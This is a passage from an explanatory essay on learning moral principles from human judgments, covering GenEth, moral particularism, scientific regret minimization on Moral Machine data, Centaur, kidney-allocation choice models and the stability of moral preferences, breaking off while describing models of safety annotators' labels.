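Much of the difficulty also lies in assigning the scores. Half of the 18 cases depend on whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, because the answer is always to accept a fully autonomous refusal. To score autonomy, someone must judge whether the patient understands his situation and is free of outside pressure, pain, the effects of medication, and "irrational fears or values that will likely change over time". The man who refuses an antibiotic for his religion counts as fully autonomous, while the man who is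 convinced he has no cancer does not. Many people would agree, but explaining why takes moral judgment, and the principle can be applied only after someone has made that judgment.

The computer scientist Ross Quinlan had raised a version of this objection to any method that describes cases by a fixed list of attributes. Anderson and Anderson reply that GenEth's list isn't fixed. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then withdraw a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. The Andersons also argue that considerations such as time and probability affect an action's scores on the existing duties and aren't further duties themselves.

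This improves on MedEthEx because a contradiction can prompt an ethicist to state something she had not thought to mention. But it helps only when a contradiction appears. In the invented example of the moderator who removes threats, recording only account age would have produced contradictions, because some new accounts posted harmless messages. If every new account in the sample had posted a threat, there would have been no contradictions, and the program would have based its rule on the wrong feature. Even when a contradiction does appear, a person still has to find the missing feature.

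### Whether moral judgment has rules to find

Some philosophers think that no list of duties, however long, would be enough. John McDowell argued in 1979 that a good person's understanding of how to live cannot be written down as a code, because applying even the most careful rules mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. This position is called moral particularism. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason for me to give it back to you, but it is no reason at all if I find out that you stole the book from the library.

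GenEth's coding assumes the opposite, that each duty always counts in the same direction. A particularist could say that when a driver is deliberately steering at a pedestrian, his autonomy gives the car no reason to leave him in control. An ethicist could preserve the rule by scoring autonomy as 0 in that case, but to choose that score she would have to use the kind of judgment that the rule was meant to state.

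Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn to judge cases without using principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried out this idea in 2006. As Anderson and Anderson describe the work, his network classified acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences. Guarini argued that some classification may be possible without consulting explicit principles. But he thought principles best explained how people reconsider their verdicts, for example when someone points out that they have treated two similar cases differently.

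A short principle may reproduce a network's verdicts even if the network never uses a principle to reach them. Generalists, who think that morality does have principles, make a similar point about people. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that we learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in ways that others can follow. It would be hard to see how we could do this if the cases we call right had no pattern in common. A generalist can also answer Dancy's example by making the principle more exact, as in "return what you borrowed to its rightful owner". Particularists can reply that the pattern may be far too complicated to state, or impossible to describe without moral words such as "rightful".

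Fitting a rule to verdicts doesn't settle the dispute, because a program can fit any finite set of consistent verdicts by giving each case its own clause. The test is whether the number of clauses levels off as cases accumulate, as it should if the generalists are right. If the particularists are right, it should keep growing, or the ethicist should have to keep adding features and adjusting scores. MedEthEx needed four clauses for four training cases, and GenEth's driving principle needed five for six. MedEthEx's clauses also covered 14 more cases, but 12 of those followed from the assumption that each duty always counts in the same direction, which Dancy denies.

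## Finding moral principles with a neural network trained on the Moral Machine

MedEthEx learned its principle from four training cases that its own team scored. The Moral Machine, a website run by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, has collected roughly forty million moral decisions from people in more than 200 countries. Visitors decide what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. In one dilemma, the car can stay in its lane and kill a girl, an old woman and a dog crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an infant, a woman and a dog crossing legally. The site has twenty types of character, including doctors, athletes, criminals and cats, and varies who is in the car's path and whether they are obeying the signal.

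In a dataset as large as the Moral Machine's, even trivial effects are statistically significant, and researchers don't know in advance which of the many combinations of characters and circumstances to test. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed a way to find the considerations that a simple model of moral choice has missed. They tried it on 15.2 million judgments about dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

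### A simple model and a network

The simple model gives each group a value:

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *l*ᵢ is the number of characters of type *i* in the group, and *u*ᵢ is how much each of them counts. *f*ₘ is 1 if moral principle *m* applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ*ₘ is the strength of that principle. The researchers started with two principles, which count against a group if the car would have to swerve to save it or if its members are crossing illegally. The predicted chance that a participant saves the group on the left is

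P(left) = e^*v*(left) / (e^*v*(left) + e^*v*(right))

so two groups of equal value each have a 50% chance.

This model has 22 weights. The researchers then trained a neural network with more than 3,000 weights on the same judgments, giving it the same facts about each dilemma but no principles. The network did worse than the simple model on small samples but better on large ones, so the simple model was missing something systematic.

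To find out what the simple model was missing, the researchers listed the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. They identified a consideration that the dilemmas had in common, added it to the simple model as a new principle, refitted the weights and made a new list. They stopped when the two models predicted about equally well. The method is called scientific regret minimization because it concentrates on errors that the simple model could have avoided.

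### Why the network is a better target than the votes

It might seem more natural to compare the simple model with what people actually chose. But if *f* is the true share of people who would save a group, *y* is the share in the data and *g* is the simple model's prediction, then on average

(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + *σ*²

where *σ*² is the noise in the votes. The biggest gaps between the model and the data may therefore be mostly noise.

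For example, imagine 1,000 dilemmas in which 70% of people would save the group on the left, with ten people voting on each. The simple model correctly predicts 70% for 980 of the dilemmas but wrongly predicts 45% for the other 20. In about 74 of the 980, the vote will differ from the correct prediction by 30 points or more by chance. These differences are larger than the model's real errors, which are 25 points. If a network is always within 5 points of the true percentage, it will differ from the simple model by at most 5 points on the 980 and by at least 20 points on the 20, so ranking the dilemmas by this difference puts all the real errors at the top.

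The network can be this accurate because it learns from many similar dilemmas at once, much as the equations fitted to clinicians' ratings left out the clinicians' lapses. Researchers rely on the same idea when they fit grading rubrics to a reward model's labels instead of raw human labels. The approach works only if the network's errors are smaller than the noise in the human judgments, and it can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

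Agrawal and colleagues give real examples. The table shows the share of people who would kill the humans.

| Dilemma | People | Votes | Simple model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four humans against a dog and three cats | 649 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| Old woman and pregnant woman, crossing illegally, against a dog and a cat | 924 | 5.1% | 59.1% | 25.8% |
| Humans crossing illegally against animals crossing legally | 2,541 | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

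The first dilemma has the largest gap between the simple model and the votes. But only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans in 44 very similar dilemmas, so it is hard to believe that 99.4% did in this one. With 649 voters, sampling error would be only a percentage point or two, so it can't explain the difference. Something may have gone wrong when the site recorded the answers. Ignoring this vote was probably right, but the network might also ignore a dilemma that people really did treat differently from all the similar ones. Particularists think there should be some dilemmas like that.

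### The principles they added

The third dilemma in the table led to the first new principle. Suppose a human counts for 0.8 and a dog for 0.2, crossing legally adds 1, and having to swerve subtracts 0.4. If the car is heading for a human crossing illegally, and the alternative is to hit a dog crossing legally, the human's value is 0.4 and the dog's is 1.2. The model therefore predicts that only 31% of people will save the human, but about 70% did. Raising the value of every human would fix this case, but it would also give too much weight to the number of humans when both groups are human. Instead, a group can get a single bonus of 1.6 for being human when the other group is animals. This raises the prediction to 69% without changing the predictions for the other dilemmas.

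The second new principle favoured the young over the old. Both contrasts were among six that the website's designers had varied, and the researchers added the other four: male or female, fit or fat, high or low status, and more or fewer people. The first round therefore mostly recovered the design of the task, but this is useful evidence that the procedure works, since nobody had given the network the contrasts. A more conventional search, which started with 1,562 features, including all pairs and triples of the original ones, reached only 75.8% accuracy. Recognising that one group is human and the other animal can require looking at all twenty character types at once.

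Later rounds added contrasts that the designers had not deliberately varied, such as pregnant women or doctors versus other people, and criminals versus animals. They also let each contrast depend on the crossing signal and the position of the car.

| Model | Judgments predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two starting principles only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
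| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With more contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations (the final model) | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up how people voted on each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last figure overstates what any model could achieve, because the lookup used the same votes it was predicting. The final model matched the network, but the added principles together improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. They matter more in some dilemmas, such as those between saving humans and saving animals, where the starting model often predicted the wrong majority.

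The final model's 211 weights are easy to misread if taken one at a time, although Agrawal and colleagues call the model entirely interpretable. The weight for a dog is 0.333 and the weight for an old man is 0.271, but this doesn't mean that people preferred dogs to old men, because a separate weight of 1.034 favours humans over animals. Hoffman's example of a misleading negative weight shows the same problem.

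### Testing the principles on new people

The researchers took three of their findings and ran preregistered experiments on them, recruiting 2,086 people online. These were counterfactual tests on human judges.

In the first experiment, people chose between saving a human and saving a dog. Depending on the crossing signal and the position of the car, they saved a criminal 63% to 78% of the time and a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man 79% to 91% of the time. They saved the criminal less often than the other men in all 18 comparisons, which confirmed the prediction that people treat criminals worse. Most participants still saved the criminal over the dog in all six set-ups, but most visitors to the Moral Machine had saved the dog in three of them. A rule about whom to save would therefore have depended on which group the researchers asked.

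The second experiment was about children who cross illegally. When a boy was crossing illegally, visitors to the Moral Machine saved him rather than an old man 64% of the time. If each of them had an adult with him, the figure fell to 52%. When the boy was crossing legally, the adults made no difference. The researchers suggested that people excuse children for crossing illegally but not the adults with them. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they expected were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they expected no difference showed none. However, the supplementary table shows the young side being saved more often with an adult present, the opposite of the original effect. Swapped column headings may explain this, but the result is hard to rely on until someone checks.

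The third experiment supported all eight of the researchers' predictions about what people do when there is no crossing signal. For example, when the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a woman, 14% of people saved the man, well below 25%, the average of the figures for a man crossing legally and a man crossing illegally. When the car was heading for the woman, the figure without a signal was close to the corresponding average. People seem to give the benefit of the doubt to the person they would rather save.

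These experiments are better evidence of tacit criteria than accuracy is, but they don't show that the researchers have named the criteria correctly. Agrawal and colleagues explain the first result by saying that people dehumanize criminals. The rule "save innocent people before animals" would predict the same choices without implying that anyone regards criminals as less than human. The researchers reply that the low weight on criminals already accounts for a wish to punish them, but this assumes that adding up the characters' weights, as the model does, is correct.

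The network can't settle this, because it only shows which choices are predictable. Agrawal and colleagues see an advantage in having people name the principles, since a person can reject accidents of the data. They mention a medical network that had learned to use which hospital an image came from. But researchers are likely to name ideas they already know from moral philosophy and law. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to reduce this risk by asking untrained participants to describe the morphed faces.

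### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine doesn't let visitors say that a car should ignore a person's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which group a driverless car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

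The same person could easily think that a car should ignore sex and still save the woman when forced to choose. The rule "save women" would then predict her forced choices very well but badly misrepresent what she wants cars to do. Scientific regret minimization couldn't reveal this problem, because the votes, the network and the simple model all leave out the option she prefers.

The creators of the Moral Machine replied that the wording had made the third option, equality, more attractive, because only the first two mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On the question about sex, 92.6% still chose it. But the creators pointed out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. On one of these, about whether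 to favour people who obey the law, 53.1% now preferred to save the law-abiding.

The creators also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each consideration should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most of the strong preferences from the dilemmas also appeared in the slider data, including those for saving the young and for saving people who cross legally. For sex and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. The clearest conflict was over social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but preferred to treat everyone equally on the sliders. The creators accepted that these visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in their choices.

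The sliders may have made people look more consistent than they were, since each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Still, the evidence is fairly clear that people's forced choices on sex and status don't show how they want cars to behave. It's less clear for age, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment, while the slider users still favoured the young. The final choice model has weights for status, fitness and homelessness, so anyone who programmed a car with it would build in preferences that many people reject when asked directly.

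### Centaur and the four experts

Scientific regret minimization normally needs a large set of judgments on a single task to train the network. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) avoided this requirement by using Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. The researchers had trained Centaur further on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

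They used Centaur to study a task in which fewer than 100 people had judged which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew that the experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time when they approved only one of the two products. The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. Its proposed explanation was that participants picked the product with more approvals and used the best expert's rating to break ties.

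This strategy fitted the choices better than the three standard ones the researchers had tried, but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises complicated models, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. In the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy didn't, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a better expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and following the best expert, which improved the score to 71.7. They concluded that people combine simple strategies and don't use a weighted sum.

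That conclusion may not follow. Counting approvals gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the researchers represented following the best expert with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the model averages the two sets equally, the result is another weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The weighted sum they rejected used 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the two sums differ only in how much each expert counts. As Hoffman warned, good predictions can't show whether people are mixing two strategies or giving the best expert extra weight.

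Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* and described the result in the second way. They gave a language model the current strategy's code and the choices that Centaur had predicted better, and asked it to rewrite the code. After five rounds, the best version scored 71.73, and several versions gave extra weight to the best expert.

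### Whether Centaur models human cognition

Critics doubt that Centaur makes its predictions in anything like the way people make choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always answer J. A model that followed instructions would have answered J every time, but Centaur continued to predict what people had chosen, and outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it still outperformed those models when given only the participant's earlier choices. Its predictions were worse than with the original text, however, so it had made some use of the missing information.

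Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, found in 2025 that Centaur could sometimes repeat 256 digits perfectly, far more than human short-term memory can hold. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, also from 2025, reports that Centaur predicts people's choices well but behaves differently from people when it makes the choices itself.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested whether models of this kind rely only on patterns in people's earlier choices. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then replaced the details of what participants had seen and the feedback they had received with generic placeholders. This destroyed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than guessing, so the models had evidently been using the content of the tasks. Oh and Gobet regard the models as estimates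 of how predictable people's choices are. They don't consider them theories of cognition, because the models don't explain how anyone makes a choice.

Scientific regret minimization requires only such an estimate, so Centaur can be useful for it without thinking like a person. The estimate is less trustworthy for unfamiliar tasks. On experiments unlike those in the training data, only three of the fourteen models beat the best model without the psychological training. Centaur was trained on the four-experts task, but not on data from the participants in this analysis.

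But it matters which information Centaur uses. If a participant tends to press the same key twice in a row, Centaur can learn this from the earlier choices and predict the next one. A strategy based only on the experts' ratings can't, so the choices it gets wrong for this reason will appear on the list of avoidable errors. A researcher who looks for the reason in the ratings may then invent a principle to explain a key-pressing habit. The choices that Binz and colleagues examined shared a pattern in the ratings, so such a habit is a less likely explanation in their case.

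New experiments can help to distinguish such explanations. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system in which language models propose rival theories, design choice problems for which the theories make different predictions, and test the theories on people recruited online. After five rounds and 250 participants, the system had two theories of the expert-ratings task. One was a mixture of strategies, and the other was a single weighted sum in which each expert's weight is their accuracy raised to a power that varies between participants. A power of 0 gives every expert the same weight, while a power of 10 turns accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% into weights of about 0.35, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01, so the best expert outweighs the other three together. One formula can therefore produce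 both strategies that Binz and colleagues had combined.

The system also passed tests on simulated participants that followed rules chosen by the researchers. It usually recovered textbook strategies within five rounds, but needed twenty to get close to unusual ones, such as going against the majority of the experts. Jagadish and colleagues attribute this to the language models' bias towards established theories. Automating the search therefore doesn't remove the tendency to find principles researchers already know. In a version of the task with graded ratings, though, the system proposed that each extra point on an expert's rating matters less than the one before, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed this theory's distinctive predictions.

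## Modelling how people choose who receives a kidney

A mistaken theory of how people choose could do more harm in kidney allocation than in product ratings, because researchers have proposed using models fitted to people's moral choices to help decide which patients get a transplant. In a typical study, participants choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, given a few features such as how long each has waited and how many years of life each would gain. Researchers then train a model to predict these choices. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) extends this approach to heart transplants.

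### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

An early model of how people choose who receives a kidney came from Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. A patient joins a kidney exchange with a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. An algorithm then looks for swaps between these pairs that give as many patients as possible a kidney. Sometimes different swaps would help the same number of patients. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, but one of them must go without. The standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily, and Freedman and colleagues wanted to use people's moral judgments instead.

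They first asked 100 people which features an allocation policy morally ought to consider. The most common answers were age (which the instructions had given as an example), health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. The researchers gave each kind of patient a score *p* such that

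P(*i* chosen over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first patient 1/1.236 = 81% of the time. People who thought the cancer only a slight disadvantage might still choose the healthier patient every time, so, as Freedman and colleagues point out, a score about four times as high doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important.

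The adapted algorithm matches as many patients as it can, and uses the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that match the same number. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard and adapted algorithms each matched about 62% of patients. The standard algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring, who were old and had a history of heavy drinking and cancer. Almost all of the change affected pairs who are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

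The researchers then replaced the scores with eight nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and this made very little difference. Errors in the fitted weights would therefore matter here mainly if they changed the ranking. That is reassuring, given how hard it was to tell Dawes's random weights from real ones. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights on real patients. They also hoped that such methods would learn genuine moral principles and not "narrowly applicable surface features", but a study of only eight kinds of patient can't show which its model has learned.

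### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Twelve thought that whether a patient had dependents was relevant. Freedman and colleagues had dropped that feature because it came up only 18 times in their open-ended survey. Asking people to list what matters can therefore miss factors that they use when prompted.

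Half the participants applied thresholds or transformed the features in some other way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One reasoned that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

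The weight a participant gave a feature could also vary from case to case. Two participants counted dependent children only if the children or the patient were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, and a fourth dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. When the features conflicted, eight participants decided by a single feature and four added up points for each patient.

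Some participants were uneasy about their decisions. One chose a patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Four changed their minds about a feature as they talked. For example, one first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but then treated them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments.

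A weighted sum can represent a participant who adds up points, but not one who applies a threshold, because it counts a second dependent as much as the first. It also can't make the weight on children depend on the patient's age. A decision tree can do both, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that anyone could write enough rules to cover every situation, and each person would need a different tree. Neither model captures unease or a change of mind while deciding, because both learn only from the final choice.

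Even a correct weight for waiting time can leave the criterion behind it unclear. Some participants valued waiting time because they saw it as a sign of urgency, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve the longest-waiting patient first. These reasons would favour different patients if someone had waited for years in fairly good health.

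Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about self-knowledge apply to these interviews too. Each participant made only three choices, too few for the researchers to check the explanations against a pattern of behaviour. When shown descriptions of five strategies, many participants said assigning weights came closest to what they did, but they couldn't give precise weights. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

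### A model with heuristics built in

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can represent many of these habits. In the model, people decide in two steps. They first edit each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold, or counting each extra year of life less than the one before. They then compare the edited features and choose a patient.

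Cousins and colleagues derive the model from assumptions about *H*(A, B), the probability that a person chooses patient A over patient B:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference, so *H*(A, B) = 1 − *H*(B, A).
- *H*(A, B) and *H*(B, C) together determine *H*(A, C).
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible second patient against whom the first would be chosen with that probability.
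- The effect of changing two features can be worked out from the effects of changing each one alone.

If the relation in the second assumption is also continuous, these assumptions lead to the formula

*H*(A, B) = *σ*( Σ [*h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ)] )

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two patients' values on feature *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the editing function that turns that value into points. The S-shaped function *σ* turns the difference in points into a probability. With the common choice *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*), a one-point lead gives a probability of 73%. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A leads C by two, which gives 88%.

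If every editing function is a straight line, *h*ᵢ(*x*) = *w*ᵢ*x*, the formula becomes logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The functions can also take other shapes, such as *h*(0) = 0 and *h*(1) = *h*(2) = 1 for a person who cares only whether a patient has dependents. Relaxing the fourth assumption lets the editing functions depend on a "context" feature, so extra years of life might count for more if the patient has no dependents.

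The researchers fitted a separate model to each person. They required every editing function to only rise or only fall, so more years of life could not count for a patient in one part of the scale and against them in another. The program tried each feature as the context and kept the one that gave the fewest errors on a held-out fifth of the training data. It chose the points by minimising prediction error plus a small penalty for editing functions that differed greatly between contexts.

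The data came from the repeated-session experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which yielded more than 300 usable choices per person on average. Cousins and colleagues trained each model on 70% of a person's choices, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. They also simulated five judges who followed heuristics from the interviews.

| Average accuracy | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated judges |
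|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The simulated judges follow known rules, so they can be used to test whether the two-step model recovers those rules. One judge gave a patient one point for having any dependents and one point for having waited more than six years. The fitted editing functions rose at those two thresholds, whereas logistic regression could show only that both features mattered. On real people's choices, however, the two-step model was practically no more accurate than logistic regression.

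The model's supposed advantage is that it describes how people decide. In the version fitted to Participant 4 of the first study, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents. The model's accuracy for this person was 78%, compared with 76% for logistic regression, but these figures varied by 4 or 5 points between random splits, so predictive accuracy gives little reason to prefer the more detailed account.

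### Where the assumptions do the work

Building in plausible heuristics reduces the number of candidate models, and Cousins and colleagues found that their model needed fewer examples than the others to reach high accuracy. But when two models predict equally well, we can't use accuracy to choose between them. The choice then depends largely on the models' assumptions, which here come from psychological research and from what people said in interviews.

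The two-step form alone excludes almost nothing. Cousins and colleagues prove that it can fit any pattern of choices if the order of the patients makes no difference and the possible patients can be listed. If each patient's score is a different power of two, the difference between two scores identifies both patients, and the second step can look up the answer. The other assumptions make the model informative, but the third can't literally hold in the first study, which had only 81 possible patients.

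The second assumption excludes some of the heuristics that people reported. For example, the participant who dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time would be indifferent between otherwise identical patients who had waited one and three years, and between those who had waited three and five. The model must then also treat her as indifferent between patients who had waited one and five years, although she might well think that a four-year difference matters.

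Counting how many features favour each patient causes a similar problem:

| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a judge picks whichever patient is better on more features. If B beats A on two features, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two, the judge's choices form a cycle that no assignment of points to individual patients can reproduce. One of the five simulated judges used this rule, and it was the only one for whom the two-step model did not outperform both logistic regression and the neural network. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices can violate their assumptions, which they see as describing an ideal decision-maker.

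Stating the assumptions is still an improvement because researchers can then test them. They could show pairs of patients to Participant 4 in which both patients have one dependent and differ only in the years of life they would gain. The two-step model predicts she will be nearly indifferent, while a weighted sum with a positive weight on years of life predicts she will favour the patient who gains more. The result might not reveal the order in which she considers the features, just as the matching heuristic's success with bail decisions could not reveal the order there.

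Cousins and colleagues suggest replacing heuristics that stem from tiredness or bias with rules the person prefers. But someone has to identify those heuristics first, because choices alone don't distinguish a person's values from her mistakes.

### The same patients on another day

All these models assume that people have stable preferences to learn. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants answered the easiest repeated questions the same way at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions in the second study, they gave their own most common answer 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who does this 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, would give different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × .86 × .14). Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one repeated question.

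The larger study in *Moral Change or Noise?* analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. People also change their answers to moral questions that don't involve kidneys. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) reports that, after about a week, an average of 14% of participants revised their judgment in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

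Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. In the earlier kidney study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. A person with fixed criteria could behave this way. With the same weights, the two-step formula gives the same answer 99% of the time when one patient leads by 4.6 points and 86% of the time when the lead is 1.8 points.

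To find out whether the criteria themselves changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible choices on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Models of a simulated judge who always followed one rule agreed on 88.6%, rather than 100%, because each model had learned from a single session. The researchers took the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people changed how they decided.

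But the simulated judge made no mistakes, and a person with fixed criteria who sometimes made mistakes on close choices would also fall below 88.6%. The small difference between 79.6% and 73.4% understates how distinctive people are, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports that models from different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −.12). Noise alone should not produce this decline, so some people's criteria probably did shift a little. The 147 participants whose answers and fitted models were both more consistent relied increasingly on their most important feature. The 153 who were less consistent on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, and one type of neural network had an error rate 16 percentage points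 higher on their choices.

People who answered more consistently were no better at reporting what drove their choices. Their importance ratings were, if anything, further from their fitted weights, apparently because they named features they hardly used. The difference was barely significant and did not appear when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

Relying on fewer features could mean that participants were getting tired, in which case a model should follow their earlier answers. It could also mean that they had worked out what they cared about, in which case the model should follow their later ones. Both explanations fit the same choices, so the researchers would need to ask people why they began relying on fewer features.

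People keep giving the same answer to easy choices, which is good evidence that they have settled criteria for them. The evidence is weaker for close choices, which researchers most need in order to locate a threshold or compare two weights. In a close choice, a person may have a criterion but apply it unreliably, or may have no preference and pick someone because the survey requires it. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) notes that earlier work had looked only at strict preferences, and it studies indecision instead.

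Even when the person choosing is indifferent between two patients, the choice matters to the patients. On one of the controversial questions, participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time. A tie-breaking algorithm that used only the ranking would always put A first, although a survey on another day might have favoured B.

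## Inferring safety annotators' policies from their labels

AI developers pay annotators to mark a model's answers as safe or unsafe, then use the labels to train and evaluate models. These annotators disagree too. If they mean different things by "unsafe", the trained model learns a mixture of policies that nobody chose. Hiring experts doesn't necessarily help. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether an AI system's responses were therapeutically appropriate.

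Oesterling and colleagues say annotators may disagree because they misunderstand the task, because the written policy is ambiguous, or because they have different values. A developer should respond to misunderstanding with better training, to ambiguity with clearer wording, and to differences in values with deliberation about whose views to follow. A majority vote hides which of these problems the developer has. Ambiguity and differences in values can also overlap. One published principle asks for answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and nobody could make that precise without deciding whose idea of freedom to use.

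The researchers fitted an imitation model, which they call an Annotator Policy Model, to each annotator's labels. They chose this over asking annotators for their reasons, which is expensive and relies on people's unreliable accounts of their own criteria.

### From a text to a policy

The method starts with a list of concepts. To build it, the researchers had GPT-4o, a language model, pick out the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and AI answers with safety labels. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts, ranging from "weaponry" to "pet care".

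Another program then marks which concepts each text contains. It converts the text and every concept into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and marks the ten or so concepts closest to the text as present. Every annotator's model is given the same marks, so two models can differ only in how they use them.

Finally, the researchers fit one of two simple models to the annotator's labels. The first is a logistic regression with no negative weights:

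P(unsafe) = *σ*(*b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*₄₈₃*c*₄₈₃), with every *w* ≥ 0

Each *c* is 1 if the text contains that concept and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the total when the text contains none of them. As in the kidney models, *σ* turns the total into a probability. When GPT-4o served as an annotator, "weaponry" got a weight of 1.328, so its presence multiplies the odds of an "unsafe" label by e^1.328, or about 3.8.

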